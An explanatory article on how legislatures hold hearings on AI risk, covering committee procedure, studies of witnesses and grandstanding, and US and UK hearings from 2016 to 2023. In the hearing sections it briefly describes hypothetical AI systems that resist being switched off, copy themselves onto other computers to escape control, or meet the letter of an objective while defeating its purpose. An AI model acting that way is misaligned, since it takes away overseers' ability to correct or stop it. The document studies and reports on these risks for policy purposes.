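# Legislative hearings on AI risk: how committees weigh catastrophic-risk claims against near-term harms

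## How a legislative hearing works and who is invited to speak

At a legislative hearing, which is usually open to the public, committee members listen to statements from people outside the committee and then question them. Members hold hearings to learn about a subject, examine a bill, or see how officials have carried out an existing law. The US Congress has held hearings on artificial intelligence since at least 2016. Since 2023, AI researchers, company executives and former employees have told legislators in several countries that advanced AI could cause mass death or escape human control. Other witnesses, often on the same panel, have asked the same committees to address harms that AI systems already cause. Because a committee has limited hearing days and witness seats, it ends up weighing these claims against each other even if no member intends to.

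### Catastrophic, existential and near-term

Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes death or damage on a very large scale, for example through a biological weapon or an attack on a power grid. Existential risk is catastrophic risk that involves human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. An engineered pandemic that killed fifty million people and then ended would be catastrophic but, on most accounts, not existential. Near-term harm is harm that AI systems cause now or are about to cause, such as a lender's model rejecting Black applicants more often than equally creditworthy white ones, or a scammer using a cloned voice to trick a pensioner out of her savings.

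"Catastrophic" describes the size of a harm and "near-term" its timing, though people often speak as if the two were opposites. If someone with modest training used a chatbot's advice to make and release a pathogen next spring, the harm would be both near-term and catastrophic. A committee member who thinks of catastrophe as a subject for later decades may put off dealing with that risk, along with everything else labeled catastrophic. "Near-term" also doesn't fit discrimination very well, because a biased scoring system can keep doing damage for as long as anyone uses it.

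The evidence witnesses can offer depends on the harm they describe. A witness on fraud can bring a victim and a bank statement, while a witness on extinction has to rely on experiments, analogies and an argument about systems that do not exist yet. Bioweapons fall somewhere between, since researchers can test what information about pathogens a current model can provide but cannot carry out an attack.

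Several other terms come up often in testimony. Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Witnesses define AGI differently, and that alone can lead them to predict different dates for it. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems.

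### From the chair's choice to the printed record

The chair of a US congressional committee, who belongs to the majority party, chooses the subject of a hearing from within the committee's jurisdiction. Rule X of the House of Representatives assigns legislative subjects to each standing committee, and the Senate has a similar rule. AI falls under several committees. In the Senate, the Commerce Committee handles science and consumer protection. In both chambers, the Judiciary Committees handle civil liberties and competition law, and the Armed Services Committees handle weapons. The House Energy and Commerce Committee shares much of the jurisdiction over AI with the Science, Space, and Technology Committee. One committee can therefore examine a chatbot as a consumer product while another examines it as a threat to national security, and they will hear from different witnesses.

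*Senate Committee Hearings* (2026), a guide from the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, describes how Senate committees arrange witnesses. Nobody can testify without an invitation. Committee staff look for candidates and often interview them before the chair sends a formal letter. Committees generally try to get a range of opinion, but they are free to invite only witnesses who hold the same view.

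In the House, minority-party members may call their own witnesses on at least one day of a hearing if a majority of them ask the chair before the hearing ends. The Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2025) traces this "minority witness rule" to a reform act of 1970. The Senate has a similar rule, with an exception for its Appropriations Committee. Members seldom invoke either rule. The House rule mostly affects negotiations before the hearing, in which the ranking member, the minority's senior member on the committee, speaks for the minority. Because the minority could force an extra day, the majority usually gives it one or more places on the panel. If negotiations fail altogether, minority members can stage a shadow hearing, which looks like a hearing but has none of a committee's formal powers.

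Even when the minority has forced a day of hearings, the chair controls the date, the place and the arrangement of the witnesses, and the committee alone judges which testimony is pertinent. Members need not listen to a witness who strays from the announced subject. This gives committees considerable power over which AI risks are discussed. If the chair announces a hearing on chatbots and children, the committee can cut short a witness who wants to talk about extinction. It can likewise exclude testimony about job loss from a hearing on biological weapons.

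House committee chairs must give a week's notice of a hearing unless the committee waives it or the chair and ranking member agree there is good reason to hold it sooner, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings* (2025). Co-Equal, a group that publishes guidance on congressional procedure, notes that some committees' rules also require the chair to send members a memorandum on the hearing's purpose and witnesses.

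Each witness then files written testimony, the full statement for the record, which is usually much longer than what the witness says aloud. Committees seldom limit its length. Senate witnesses must file at least a day before the hearing, and individual committees usually ask for the statement 24 to 72 hours ahead, according to the Congressional Research Service's companion guide on witness testimony, also titled *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026). Staff read the statements, sometimes summarise them for the press, and draft questions from them, so a member's seemingly spontaneous question may be one that an aide wrote in advance.

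Members make opening remarks, the chair introduces the witnesses, and each witness speaks for about five minutes. Committees often seat witnesses who disagree on the same panel, where all of them make their statements before questions begin. The committee decides the speaking order, so staff can schedule one witness after another to let the later speaker answer the earlier one. They may also position a celebrity to get the most camera coverage.

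After witnesses testify, committee members question them in timed rounds. According to the Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2015), House rules guarantee every member who wants it five minutes to question each witness, and a committee can let chosen members or its staff continue for up to an hour, split equally between the parties. The Senate has no chamber-wide limit, though several of its committees have adopted one. Some committees alternate between the parties by seniority, while others use an "early bird" rule and call on members in order of arrival.

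Members who run out of time or do not attend can send questions for the record, which witnesses answer in writing. The committee may print those answers with the transcript, along with letters from people who did not testify. The video of the hearing omits this written material, which is sometimes more careful than the spoken testimony.

Most people accept an invitation to testify because it lets them publicise their views. If someone refuses, a standing committee can issue a subpoena, a legal order to appear or to hand over documents. Some committees require the chair and ranking member to approve a subpoena together, while others require a majority of the members. Any senator may administer an oath to a witness, but most committees rarely require one at hearings on legislation. Sworn testimony is more common at investigative and confirmation hearings, though some House committees traditionally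 swear in every witness.

Witnesses at House hearings have to disclose only some of their interests. Under the "Truth in Testimony" rule, a witness from outside government files a curriculum vitae and lists any federal grants, federal contracts and payments from foreign governments from the past 36 months that relate to the hearing's subject. The witness must also disclose being a director, officer or other fiduciary of an organisation with an interest in the subject, so a chief executive of an AI company would have to declare that position. As worded, however, the rule does not require an engineer to disclose shares in the same company, or a professor who studies extinction risk to disclose a grant from a private foundation. Both sides in the AI dispute accuse each other of having such interests, and a member who wants to know about them has to use question time to ask.

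### Seven minutes for each witness

Take an invented hearing with five witnesses and seven members, where everybody gets five minutes. The statements last 25 minutes and the questions 35. Divide the questions evenly and each witness has seven minutes of questioning, some of which the members fill with their own words. If members talk for half the time, a witness has three and a half minutes in which to answer all seven of them. (Read literally, the House's guarantee of five minutes with each witness would come to 175 minutes. With a panel, members ordinarily take one five-minute turn and spread it over the table as they like.)

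Witnesses who fear loss of control over AI commonly make an argument with five steps, all of which the conclusion needs. The argument is that, first, companies will build AI systems more capable than people at most work. Second, they will let these systems pursue goals with little supervision. Third, present training methods do not reliably produce the goals the makers intended. Fourth, a capable system with the wrong goal would have reason to prevent people from correcting it. Fifth, it would be able to do so. In a five-minute statement, a witness has one minute for each step, or about 150 words at an ordinary speaking pace, leaving no time for evidence or proposals.

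Questioning tends to make this worse. A member who doubts the step about training can spend a whole turn on it. The next member, who has just come in from another committee, asks about deepfakes. Nobody returns to the fourth step, so the witness never gets to explain it and the argument goes into the transcript incomplete. An opponent at the same table has an easier task, because calling a step science fiction takes ten seconds and defending it takes several minutes.

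A mother can describe what a chatbot wrote to her son within five minutes, but some near-term harms take longer to explain. To show that a hiring model discriminates, a statistician has to compare error rates between groups and defend one definition of fairness over others. A witness can say in a few seconds that AI might kill everyone, but needs much longer to give the reasons. The time limit therefore disadvantages any claim that depends on a chain of reasoning, whether the harm is near-term or catastrophic. When witnesses can't present their reasoning, members can only judge whether they deserve to be believed, so it matters a great deal whom the committee has invited.

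### The British alternative

A select committee in the British House of Commons spreads the same work over months. It announces an inquiry with written terms of reference and calls for evidence, which anyone may submit. It then invites some people to give evidence in person. Afterwards, its members debate a draft in private and publish a report with conclusions and recommendations. The government normally replies in writing within two months. Committees in the Canadian and Australian parliaments work in broadly the same way.

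This arrangement suits an argument with many steps much better. A researcher whom no chair would have thought to invite can still submit twelve pages to the committee. More importantly, the members have to agree on a text, so they must decide whether they believe the argument or at least put their doubts into words. A US committee publishes reports on bills it sends to the floor and on some of its investigations, but an ordinary hearing produces a transcript, which each member can use selectively. However, a select committee's recommendations are not binding, and the government may politely reject them.

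### Whom committees call

*How Are Politicians Informed*, by the political scientists Ban, Park and You, uses records of 74,082 hearings of congressional standing committees between 1960 and 2018, with 755,540 witnesses. It sorts the witnesses by organisation, because a committee always knows a witness's organisation when it sends the invitation. The table below lists the ten of its 18 types that matter most for AI. The shares come from the paper, and the right-hand column adds examples of who would fall under each type today.

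| Type of witness | Share, 1960 to 2018 | Example at an AI hearing |
|---|---|---|
| Federal agency officials | 24.98% | An official who writes technical standards |
| State and local government | 10.56% | A state attorney general |
| Congressional | 9.81% | An auditor from Congress's own support agencies |
| Membership associations | 9.44% | An association of retired people, on fraud |
| Corporations | 8.85% | The head of a company that builds frontier models |
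| Think tanks and universities | 8.45% | A professor of computer science |
| Nonprofits | 7.52% | A civil-rights group, or an AI-safety group |
| Trade associations | 6.48% | A software industry body |
| Citizens | 2.77% | A parent |
| Labor unions | 2.29% | A union of writers or drivers |

Congress hears fewer witnesses than it used to. House committees heard 29,665 in the two years from 1977. By the end of the period studied, Congress as a whole was hearing roughly a fifth as many witnesses as at its peak in the late 1970s, though missing records exaggerate the very last part of the decline. The share of witnesses from think tanks and universities has slowly grown.

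The classification does not separate witnesses by their views on AI risk. A professor who expects extinction and one who considers such talk a distraction count as the same type, as do a civil-rights group and an AI-safety group. Ban and colleagues can still tell us what kinds of people committees turn to, and under what conditions.

They also examined whether different types of witness bring different information. For House hearings from 1997 to 2016, they counted keywords to measure how "analytical" each witness's testimony was, meaning roughly how much of it consisted of checkable statements about policy rather than anecdote and opinion. Agency officials and researchers scored highest, and religious groups and individual citizens scored lowest. The difference is modest. Witnesses spoke about 1,923 words per hearing on average, or about thirteen minutes of speech, and over that length an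 official would use some 32 more analytical keywords than a citizen.

This measure supports only cautious conclusions about AI testimony. The 134-entry word list in the *Supporting Information for How Are Politicians Informed* includes "risk", "possibl", "plausibl", "predict" and "technolog", so a witness could speculate freely about superintelligence and still score very well. Two student assistants compared pairs drawn from a sample of 100 paragraphs, and their judgments correlated with the word counts at 0.6. That is respectable for comparing large groups but a weak basis for judging any one speech. When short statements were included, a witness's unfinished question about whether somebody meant higher costs overall was among those rated most analytical.

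Ban and colleagues used House hearings on legislation for their main tests of when committees look for expertise. Committees called agency officials, researchers and corporations at higher rates when a hearing had no bill attached. When there was a specific bill, they invited more witnesses and a wider mix of them, with larger shares from unions, trade associations and membership groups. Ban and colleagues suggest that chairs use hearings without a bill to learn, and hearings on a bill to find out who will support it and to build a case.

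If this pattern holds for AI, exploratory hearings will be full of professors and company executives, who are the most likely to discuss where frontier models are heading. Unions and associations will come later with their members' present complaints. Catastrophic risk would therefore get its fullest discussion when there is nothing to vote on. This is an inference from the pattern, and the study did not test it.

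Who gets invited also depends on party control. When the House majority and the president belonged to different parties, the share of witnesses who were agency officials fell by 2.6 percentage points, and the share from think tanks and universities rose by two points, or about a fifth. The drop in officials occurred on issues the president had stressed in State of the Union addresses and was close to zero on others. Republicans ran the House under a Democratic president in 2023 and 2024, so one would expect House committees in those years to have preferred outside researchers on AI to administration officials. Since January 2025 one party has held both, so one would expect the reverse. It is less clear whether these patterns hold in the Senate, where many of the best-known AI hearings took place, because the tests did not cover it.

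Their last test has the most direct bearing on technology. Until 1995 Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment, whose staff studied scientific questions for committees and helped them sort through competing experts. The new Republican majority abolished it. Between 1990 and 1995 the House Small Business Committee had asked the office for a single report, against 55 from Energy and Commerce and Science, Space, and Technology. One might think that committees which lost their in-house experts would invite more outside ones. In these two the opposite happened: compared with other committees, the share of researchers among their witnesses fell by at least 24 percent, and it stayed down. Staff cuts in the same year may be part of the reason, since somebody has to find the scientists and work out which of them are worth hearing. With only two affected committees the exact figure is fragile.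 But these are the House committees with the largest claim on AI, and when two eminent computer scientists contradict each other in front of them, the members have fewer people of their own to ask than they had in 1994. (The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, has since built up a technology-assessment team that fills some of the gap.)

### When members make speeches

Members often use hearings to make a point rather than to learn something. Park's *When Do Politicians Grandstand* measures how often they do this. It counts a statement as grandstanding if the member praises or denounces a person or institution, takes a position on policy, or asks a question meant to embarrass a witness. At the other end of the scale are statements that describe a situation objectively or ask for information.

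Park had 12,820 transcripts of House hearings from 1997 to 2016, with just over a million statements by members. She drew 3,000 paragraphs from them and showed them in pairs to online workers, who picked the more opinionated one. To qualify, workers had to get five of six test questions right, and 169 of 387 volunteers did. Each paragraph appeared in 20 comparisons, and Park used the results to place it on a continuous scale. She then trained a set of statistical models on most of the paragraphs and used the best combination of them to score everything else from 0 to 100. On 300 held-back paragraphs, the predicted scores correlated with the workers' at about 0.70. Because the scores are relative, they can be used to compare how much members grandstand, but not to measure what fraction of a hearing is grandstanding.

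Park argues that members make speeches when they cannot make policy. The same member scored higher for display in the minority than in the majority, by 0.6 points when the president and the House majority belonged to different parties and by about 1.3 points when they belonged to the same party. These effects are real but small, since a single member's score varies from one Congress to another with a standard deviation of about 4.3 points. Ordinary members of the most powerful committees, such as Appropriations and Ways and Means, scored about 2.5 points higher there than in their other committees, presumably because the chairs of those committees write the important bills themselves. Members also scored about two points higher in committees on foreign affairs and national security, where the president has more power than Congress. Statements by chairs scored more than four points lower.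 Park treats the results as descriptive evidence, since nobody assigned members to committees or to the minority at random.

In AI hearings, then, minority-party members should make more speeches than majority-party members. That gap should be wider in 2025 and 2026, when Republicans have held both the House and the White House, than it was in 2023 and 2024. Park found that members of both parties grandstand more when the House majority and the president come from different parties, so House hearings should have had more speeches overall in 2023 and 2024. Speeches should also be more common where members believe that the president or the companies will settle the matter without Congress, since a member who sees no way to pass a law on superintelligence can still use five minutes of questioning time to lecture a chief executive.

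*Grandstanding in congressional hearings is not just about winning elections* (Lewallen, Park and Theriault, 2024) reports more grandstanding at hearings about problems than at those about solutions or how a policy is working. Most hearings on AI risk have been about a problem. If this finding and the one about expert witnesses both hold, committees hear from their best-informed panels when members are least inclined to question them. The paper also reports more grandstanding on macroeconomics, social welfare, education and civil rights, which cover job loss and discrimination. Near-term harms may therefore attract more grandstanding than extinction risk, because they involve a victim and a company to denounce, whereas warnings about loss of control have so far mostly given members an argument to follow.

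Members have reason to think that grandstanding wins votes. In research covered by Roll Call's *Why is Congress grandstanding* (2021), Park found that members who grandstand more than in the previous Congress tend to gain vote share. *Electoral rewards for political grandstanding* (Park, 2023) examined the same question using House transcripts from 1997 to 2016. Hardly any voters watch committee hearings, except those on subjects the press follows closely, so members presumably gain these votes through the newsletters and clips they make from the hearings. Park used the number of members who spoke as a rough sign of attention and found that grandstanding scores rose with it. An AI hearing with a famous witness draws cameras and many members, which makes speeches likely and a five-step argument hard to present.

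## Hearings from 2016 to early 2023: bias, jobs and surveillance

Until the spring of 2023, legislators at AI hearings asked mostly about foreign competition, lost jobs and biased software. A few asked whether machines might one day replace or endanger humanity, but witnesses tended to bring the discussion back to products already on sale.

### Competition and jobs in the Senate, 2016

On 30 November 2016 Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, chaired "The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence" in a subcommittee of the Senate Commerce Committee. A press release from his office, *Sen. Cruz Chairs First Congressional Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*, called it the first congressional hearing solely on AI. The Computing Research Association's *Senate Committee Examines the "Dawn of Artificial Intelligence"* (2016) lists four witnesses, all of whom worked in AI research: Eric Horvitz, who ran Microsoft's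 research laboratory in Redmond; Andrew Moore, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University; Steve Chien, who worked on autonomous spacecraft at NASA; and Greg Brockman, co-founder of OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory about a year old. The privacy group EPIC entered its views into the record by letter (*Hearing on "The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence"*, 2016).

Cruz opened by saying that ceding leadership in AI to China, Russia and other governments would put the United States at a technological disadvantage and could affect national security, according to remarks quoted in the Benton Institute's *Lawmakers mull US role in AI technology*. Senator Bill Nelson, a Florida Democrat, was more worried about jobs. Inverse reported that he cited a television interview in which Elon Musk predicted that robots could take so many jobs that people would depend on the government for a living.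 The prediction is weak evidence, since it was one businessman's guess. Musk, who then co-chaired OpenAI with Sam Altman, had also called AI more dangerous than nuclear weapons, but Nelson cited his forecast about jobs at the hearing.

Brockman raised long-term risk in his written testimony, *Statement of Greg Brockman*, without mentioning extinction or loss of control. He wrote that the field was moving from narrow systems, which do one thing extremely well, to general ones that would handle many tasks and improvise when they ran into trouble. He also cautioned that advanced AI had seemed imminent for decades. He asked for work on safety to start early, citing the internet, whose designers treated security as an afterthought and left companies open to hackers. For details he pointed to "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a research agenda that OpenAI had written with academic and Google researchers.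 "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" discusses machines that satisfy the letter of an objective while defeating its purpose.

Brockman wanted more government funding and measurement of progress in AI, neither of which would have constrained OpenAI or any other company. The government had spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI-related technology in 2015, and he cited evidence that the best level of spending on basic research in general was two to four times the actual level. He asked for public contests like the Pentagon's races for self-driving cars. In 2004 the best entrant covered seven miles of a 150-mile desert course, and three years later six of eleven teams finished a course laid out like a city. He also wanted officials to monitor the field and forecast its progress.

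### General AI in the committees of 2018

Two years later, the House Science Committee put artificial general intelligence (AGI) on its agenda by name, for a hearing on 26 June 2018. According to the committee's charter for the hearing, *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), it would explain how narrow and general intelligence differ and examine research towards AGI, with its "game-changing potential and implications". Members of the committee therefore knew of AGI as a branch of research well before 2023.

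In Britain, the House of Lords had set up a select committee the previous summer to consider AI's economic, ethical and social implications. Its chairman, Lord Clement-Jones, told the House of Lords (2018) that nine months of formal sessions, visits and workshops had produced a high degree of unanimity. The committee's report, *AI in the UK* (House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, 2018), covered prejudice carried over from old data into automated decisions, a few large companies' control of data, and disruption to jobs. It recommended a code for AI in all sectors of the economy, based on five principles: AI should serve the common good; it should be intelligible and fair; it should respect privacy; people should receive education that lets them flourish alongside it; and nobody should give a machine autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive human beings.

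The ban on autonomous power to hurt is the closest those principles come to addressing loss of control, but it covers only power that people grant to a machine, not power it acquires on its own. The committee must have known of the larger fear. SCL's *AI*, an article on the report, opens with Musk's comparison of AI to nuclear weapons and Stephen Hawking's remark that full artificial intelligence could end the human race.

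When the Lords debated the report that November, Lord Rees, an astronomer who had helped found a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk, said it would be rash to predict the next 20 years. The minister agreed and concluded that Britain should be ready for a whole range of possibilities (House of Lords, *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report)*, 2018). This was sensible, but it committed nobody to preparing for any particular possibility, and British committees had to return to general AI in inquiries from 2023 onwards.

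### Facial recognition and the evidence of 2019

On 26 June 2019 the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee met to discuss AI's "societal and ethical implications". The transcript, the House Science Committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), is quite different from the accounts of 2016. Eddie Bernice Johnson, the Texas Democrat who chaired the committee, opened with job advertisements that discriminated by sex and policing software that discriminated by race.

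Joy Buolamwini, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, presented the best-known figures. She had co-written a peer-reviewed audit that found an Amazon face-analysis product made errors on 0 percent of white men and 31 percent of women of color. To find this gap, she had to group the test faces by both sex and skin type. She took the idea from the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, who had shown that courts looking at race or sex separately overlooked people who faced both kinds of discrimination.

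An invented example shows how much it matters to split results by both sex and skin type. Suppose software is tested on 100 faces from each of four groups and makes no errors on white men, five on men of color, five on white women and 31 on women of color. It has failed on 41 of 400 faces, so its maker can advertise it as about 90 percent accurate. Sorting by sex alone gives an error rate of 18 percent for women, and sorting by skin type alone gives 18 percent for people of color. The 31 percent error rate for women of color appears only when the auditor sorts by both.

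Such an audit suits a hearing very well. Buolamwini could state her finding in one sentence, and the committee did not have to take a long chain of argument on trust. A sceptical member could not dismiss the finding as speculation, because anyone with the product and a set of labelled photographs could repeat the test.

She could also point to people such systems had hurt. Uber used facial recognition to check its drivers' identities. One transgender driver reported 100 checks over 18 months before the company deactivated her account. Another driver, who had lightened his photographs because the software could not detect his face, lost his account and sued for more than $200,000. At a later House Oversight Committee hearing, recorded in *Advances in AI* (2023), the California Democrat Jimmy Gomez recalled a test in which software wrongly matched about 28 members of Congress with people who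 had committed crimes.

The committee oversees an agency that could act, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, proposed that NIST regularly test AI systems and tell the public whom they were failing. Clark returned to Congress in 2025 as a co-founder of Anthropic. Members also had a recent example of government action, since San Francisco had just banned some uses of face recognition.

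Buolamwini's percentages describe how one product, as it stood before mid-2019, labelled faces as male or female. Police who compare a suspect's photograph with a database use software for a different task, which has its own error rates.

Error rates also leave out part of the harm. Meredith Whittaker, co-founder of the AI Now Institute at New York University, told the committee that a perfectly accurate system for tracking vulnerable people would still threaten their freedom. A company that fixed the errors Buolamwini found would be selling the police a better surveillance tool. Whittaker's evidence came largely from workplaces. She said Amazon's warehouses used an algorithm that tracked workers through wrist sensors, warned them when they fell behind and could fire them automatically. She also cited research that found at least nine places where police forces used crime-prediction software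 while under government investigation or oversight for biased or corrupt practices. If officers have been stopping people unlawfully, the software uses the records of those stops to predict where to send officers next.

She wanted Congress to require impact assessments before anyone bought or used such a system, make companies waive trade secrecy where it blocked audits, require disclosure when AI was used in decisions about consumers, and protect whistleblowers. Buolamwini asked for a tax of 0.5 percent on the revenue of six technology companies, which she estimated would raise more than $4 billion for research in the public interest. She said that an Amazon vice president had made false statements to discredit her work, and she wanted research funding that did not depend on the companies being studied. Georgia Tourassi, who directed health data research at Oak Ridge National Laboratory,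 was more hopeful about AI. She worried about patients' privacy and about claims of universal benefit in medical studies based on trials at a single hospital, and she offered the national laboratories as neutral testers.

The panel had much less information about jobs. When a member asked which workers AI would affect and by how much, Clark told her that everyone in the field expected a dramatic effect but none of the witnesses could quantify it.

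Good evidence did not guarantee a remedy, either. Gomez said that he and Mark Meadows, a conservative Republican, had agreed that biased face matching was a problem but "just couldn't figure out a solution."

### "We are the Neanderthal"

None of the four witnesses raised long-term risk in an opening statement, but two members raised it late in the questioning. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, liked the 24 recommendations he had counted from the panel, but he wanted to ask "the Skynet question", a reference to the computer network that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. He was struck by OpenAI's figure that the computing power used to train certain AI systems had grown more than 300,000-fold in about six years, when the usual improvement in chips would have produced a 12-fold increase.

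Clark replied that systems would become more capable and that people would eventually give them more autonomy. He wanted institutions that could cope with very powerful AI, and thought they should start by measuring the AI of 2019. He could therefore treat bias testing and preparation for the far future as the same task. Beyer then asked Buolamwini whether a machine might become conscious without anyone intending it. She answered that people with such worries sometimes overlook "the real-world issues of dumb AI", and mentioned a new study in which pedestrian-tracking software missed children more often than adults.

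Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, thought the panel had brushed Beyer off. He said that the last time a new level of intelligence came to the planet, it had gone badly for the Neanderthals, and now "we are the Neanderthal". He argued that computers that fail to notice children should be fixed, but that their failures are no reason to dismiss what their successors might do. This logic is sound, since we can infer little about the machines of 2040 from a poor pedestrian tracker in 2019. But Buolamwini was talking about where attention should go, and she supported her point with a study, while Sherman relied on an analogy.

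Sherman asked what share of AI research went into detecting and preventing self-awareness and ambition, and nobody knew. Clark began to describe OpenAI's safety team, which studied how a computer can achieve its assigned objective in a way that is "incredibly harmful to people" and hoped that systems could learn human values. Sherman cut him off, saying he did not want "to be replaced by a really nice new form of intelligence".

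Sherman's and Clark's points were more closely related than they sounded. Sherman was looking for a survival instinct like a bug's. In the usual argument about loss of control, a wrong objective is enough to give a capable system a reason to resist being switched off, even without such an instinct. Clark was explaining how systems come to have wrong objectives, which Sherman's fear depended on. Neither made the connection, and after a few seconds Sherman moved on to the Turing test.

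### The House subcommittee of March 2023

A House Oversight subcommittee held its first AI hearing of the new Congress on 8 March 2023, just over three months after ChatGPT's public release. The chair, South Carolina Republican Nancy Mace, read out a statement about ethics and transparency and then revealed that ChatGPT had written it.

The witnesses were Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google and now chair of a nonprofit concerned with technological competition; Aleksander Mądry, a computer scientist at MIT; Scott Crowder of IBM; and Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, whom the House Oversight Committee lists as the minority's witness. The subcommittee therefore heard about discrimination chiefly from the Democrats' witness. Hickok said that women had been offered less credit, disabled applicants had been shut out of jobs, and police had arrested innocent people because of biased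 facial recognition. She gave no error rates or names in her spoken statement. She asked for legislation, more hearings with the people affected, and long-overdue rules on federal agencies' own use of AI. Crowder mostly asked for more public funding for quantum computing.

Mace asked Mądry whether AI could endanger "humanity's existence" or whether that was science fiction. He said he was not too worried about a "Terminator-style scenario". He feared something "more mundane" and very corrosive, that companies would tune AI for profit as they had tuned social media, and that children would trust a chatbot and never learn to reason. Schmidt had already told her that nobody was building what people saw in those films. When Mace added "Not yet," he agreed, but said he thought it unlikely.

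This framing made the question easy to dismiss, because a witness could reject killer robots without addressing whether people could correct a very capable system. Neither man addressed that. Yet Schmidt did describe several possible catastrophes. He said AI could help to make "lots of bad viruses", and that although training a model was expensive, a terrorist could run the finished model on a laptop. He imagined a war that begins and ends in a millisecond, too fast for any human decision, and admitted that he had no good solution. He also worried that a military computer might have learned to pursue a different outcome from the one its operator or society wanted, which is the problem Clark had tried to explain to Sherman. Schmidt presented all this as a matter of national security, and members took it seriously. Kweisi Mfume, a Maryland Democrat, said that what he had heard "scared the hell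 out of me".

Schmidt's remedy was for America to win, and he asked for research funding, a civilian academy to train technologists for government, and rules making online platforms trace the origin of content, know their users and publish how their algorithms work. He was optimistic about jobs, pointing out that the country was short of truck drivers after 20 years of predictions about automation. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, remained concerned and cited 12,000 job cuts at Google's parent company, whose chief executive had named AI as a key area for investment.

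Courthouse News' *AI experts warn against abdicating regulation to Big Tech* reported that the panel had told Congress to regulate now. The transcript shows less agreement. Mądry called regulation an important tool but warned against rushing it, and wanted officials to start by asking companies what their algorithms were for. Schmidt thought legislators should only "work on the edges where you have misuse". Gerry Connolly, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, recalled how little Congress had done about social media and said he would not "bet the farm" on quick rules for AI.

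Mace closed by returning to the question her witnesses had set aside, saying that within five years, if not already, "AI will be programming AI, and then what's next?"

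## The Senate hearings of 2023: extinction warnings reach Congress

On 16 May 2023, ten weeks after Mace's hearing, the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law questioned Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company that made ChatGPT; Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer; and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University known for criticising the methods behind current AI. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was its senior Republican. They held two more hearings on AI that year, in July and September.

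Blumenthal began by playing a recording that sounded like him. Software had cloned his voice from his floor speeches, and ChatGPT had written the words. Hendrix (2023) published a rush transcript of the session in *Transcript* the same day.

### Altman's worst fear

In his opening remarks, Blumenthal called the loss of millions of jobs perhaps "the biggest nightmare". When he later questioned Altman, he quoted Altman's description of superhuman machine intelligence as "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He suggested that Altman may have been thinking of jobs, repeated that jobs were his own greatest worry, and asked what Altman's was.

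Blumenthal suggested to the witness that a claim about existential risk was about job losses, a near-term harm. The claim is hard to read that way, because huge numbers of people can lose their jobs without humanity ceasing to exist, and someone worried about employment would ordinarily say so.

Altman accepted the offer. He expected AI to affect jobs significantly but thought it was very difficult to predict how. He called GPT-4, OpenAI's latest model, "a tool, not a creature", and said it was good at tasks rather than whole jobs. He said it would eliminate some jobs entirely and create others that he believed would be much better. CNN (2023) reported that he was optimistic about "how great the jobs of the future will be". Montgomery, asked the same question, described IBM's training courses.

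Marcus also addressed jobs, saying he thought AGI would eventually replace a large fraction of human work, perhaps in 50 years. He added that he did not think employment was Altman's worst fear, and that Altman "never told us what his worst fear actually is". When Blumenthal invited him to respond, Altman said his worst fears were that the AI industry would "cause significant harm to the world", which could happen in many ways. He said that if the technology went wrong, "it can go quite wrong".

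Altman had two chances to explain the sentence and took neither. His second answer could have meant extinction, but it could also have meant rigged elections or a financial crash. Perhaps he was being evasive, or thought an argument about superhuman machines would go badly with several senators waiting to speak. No senator asked him which harms he meant, how they would come about, or how likely he thought they were.

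Thirteen senators spoke that morning, in seven-minute rounds. Apart from Blumenthal's quotation, the only mention of everyone dying came from John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, who asked the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might use the technology to kill everyone. The others mostly asked about products. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had asked ChatGPT to write a song in the style of Garth Brooks and wanted to know how Brooks would be paid. Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, had asked ChatGPT for a tweet about queues at a polling place, and it directed voters to a made-up address. Alex Padilla, a California Democrat, asked how well the models served people who did not speak English. Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, warned Altman to act early on the dangers to children.

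Towards the end, Hawley read out his running list of harms: lost jobs, invasion of privacy, manipulation of behaviour and opinion, and damage to free elections. His office's press release, *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing* (2023), highlighted election integrity and company liability in its headline. Marcus remarked that they had hardly talked about long-term risks, though he did not think "that's where we are right now". Altman said they had appropriately spent most of the time on current risks, but asked them also to discuss the challenges that more capable systems would bring, which were "maybe not super far" away.

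### Licences for models or rules for uses

To deal with those later systems, Altman suggested in his opening statement that the government might require licences and tests for AI models above some threshold of capability. Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, compared this to nuclear power, where a commission must license a reactor before anyone can build it. He wanted an agency "more nimble and smarter than Congress", which he thought would be easy to create. It would be able to put a company out of business by revoking its licence. Altman said he would be enthusiastic about that.

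Altman gave the fullest version of his proposal when Kennedy asked each witness what they would do if they were king or queen for a day. He would create an agency to license any AI effort above a certain scale. It would set safety standards based on tests for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape onto other computers, and independent experts would audit models for compliance. The self-replication test directly addresses loss of control, and it was the closest Altman came all morning to describing the fear Marcus had asked about.

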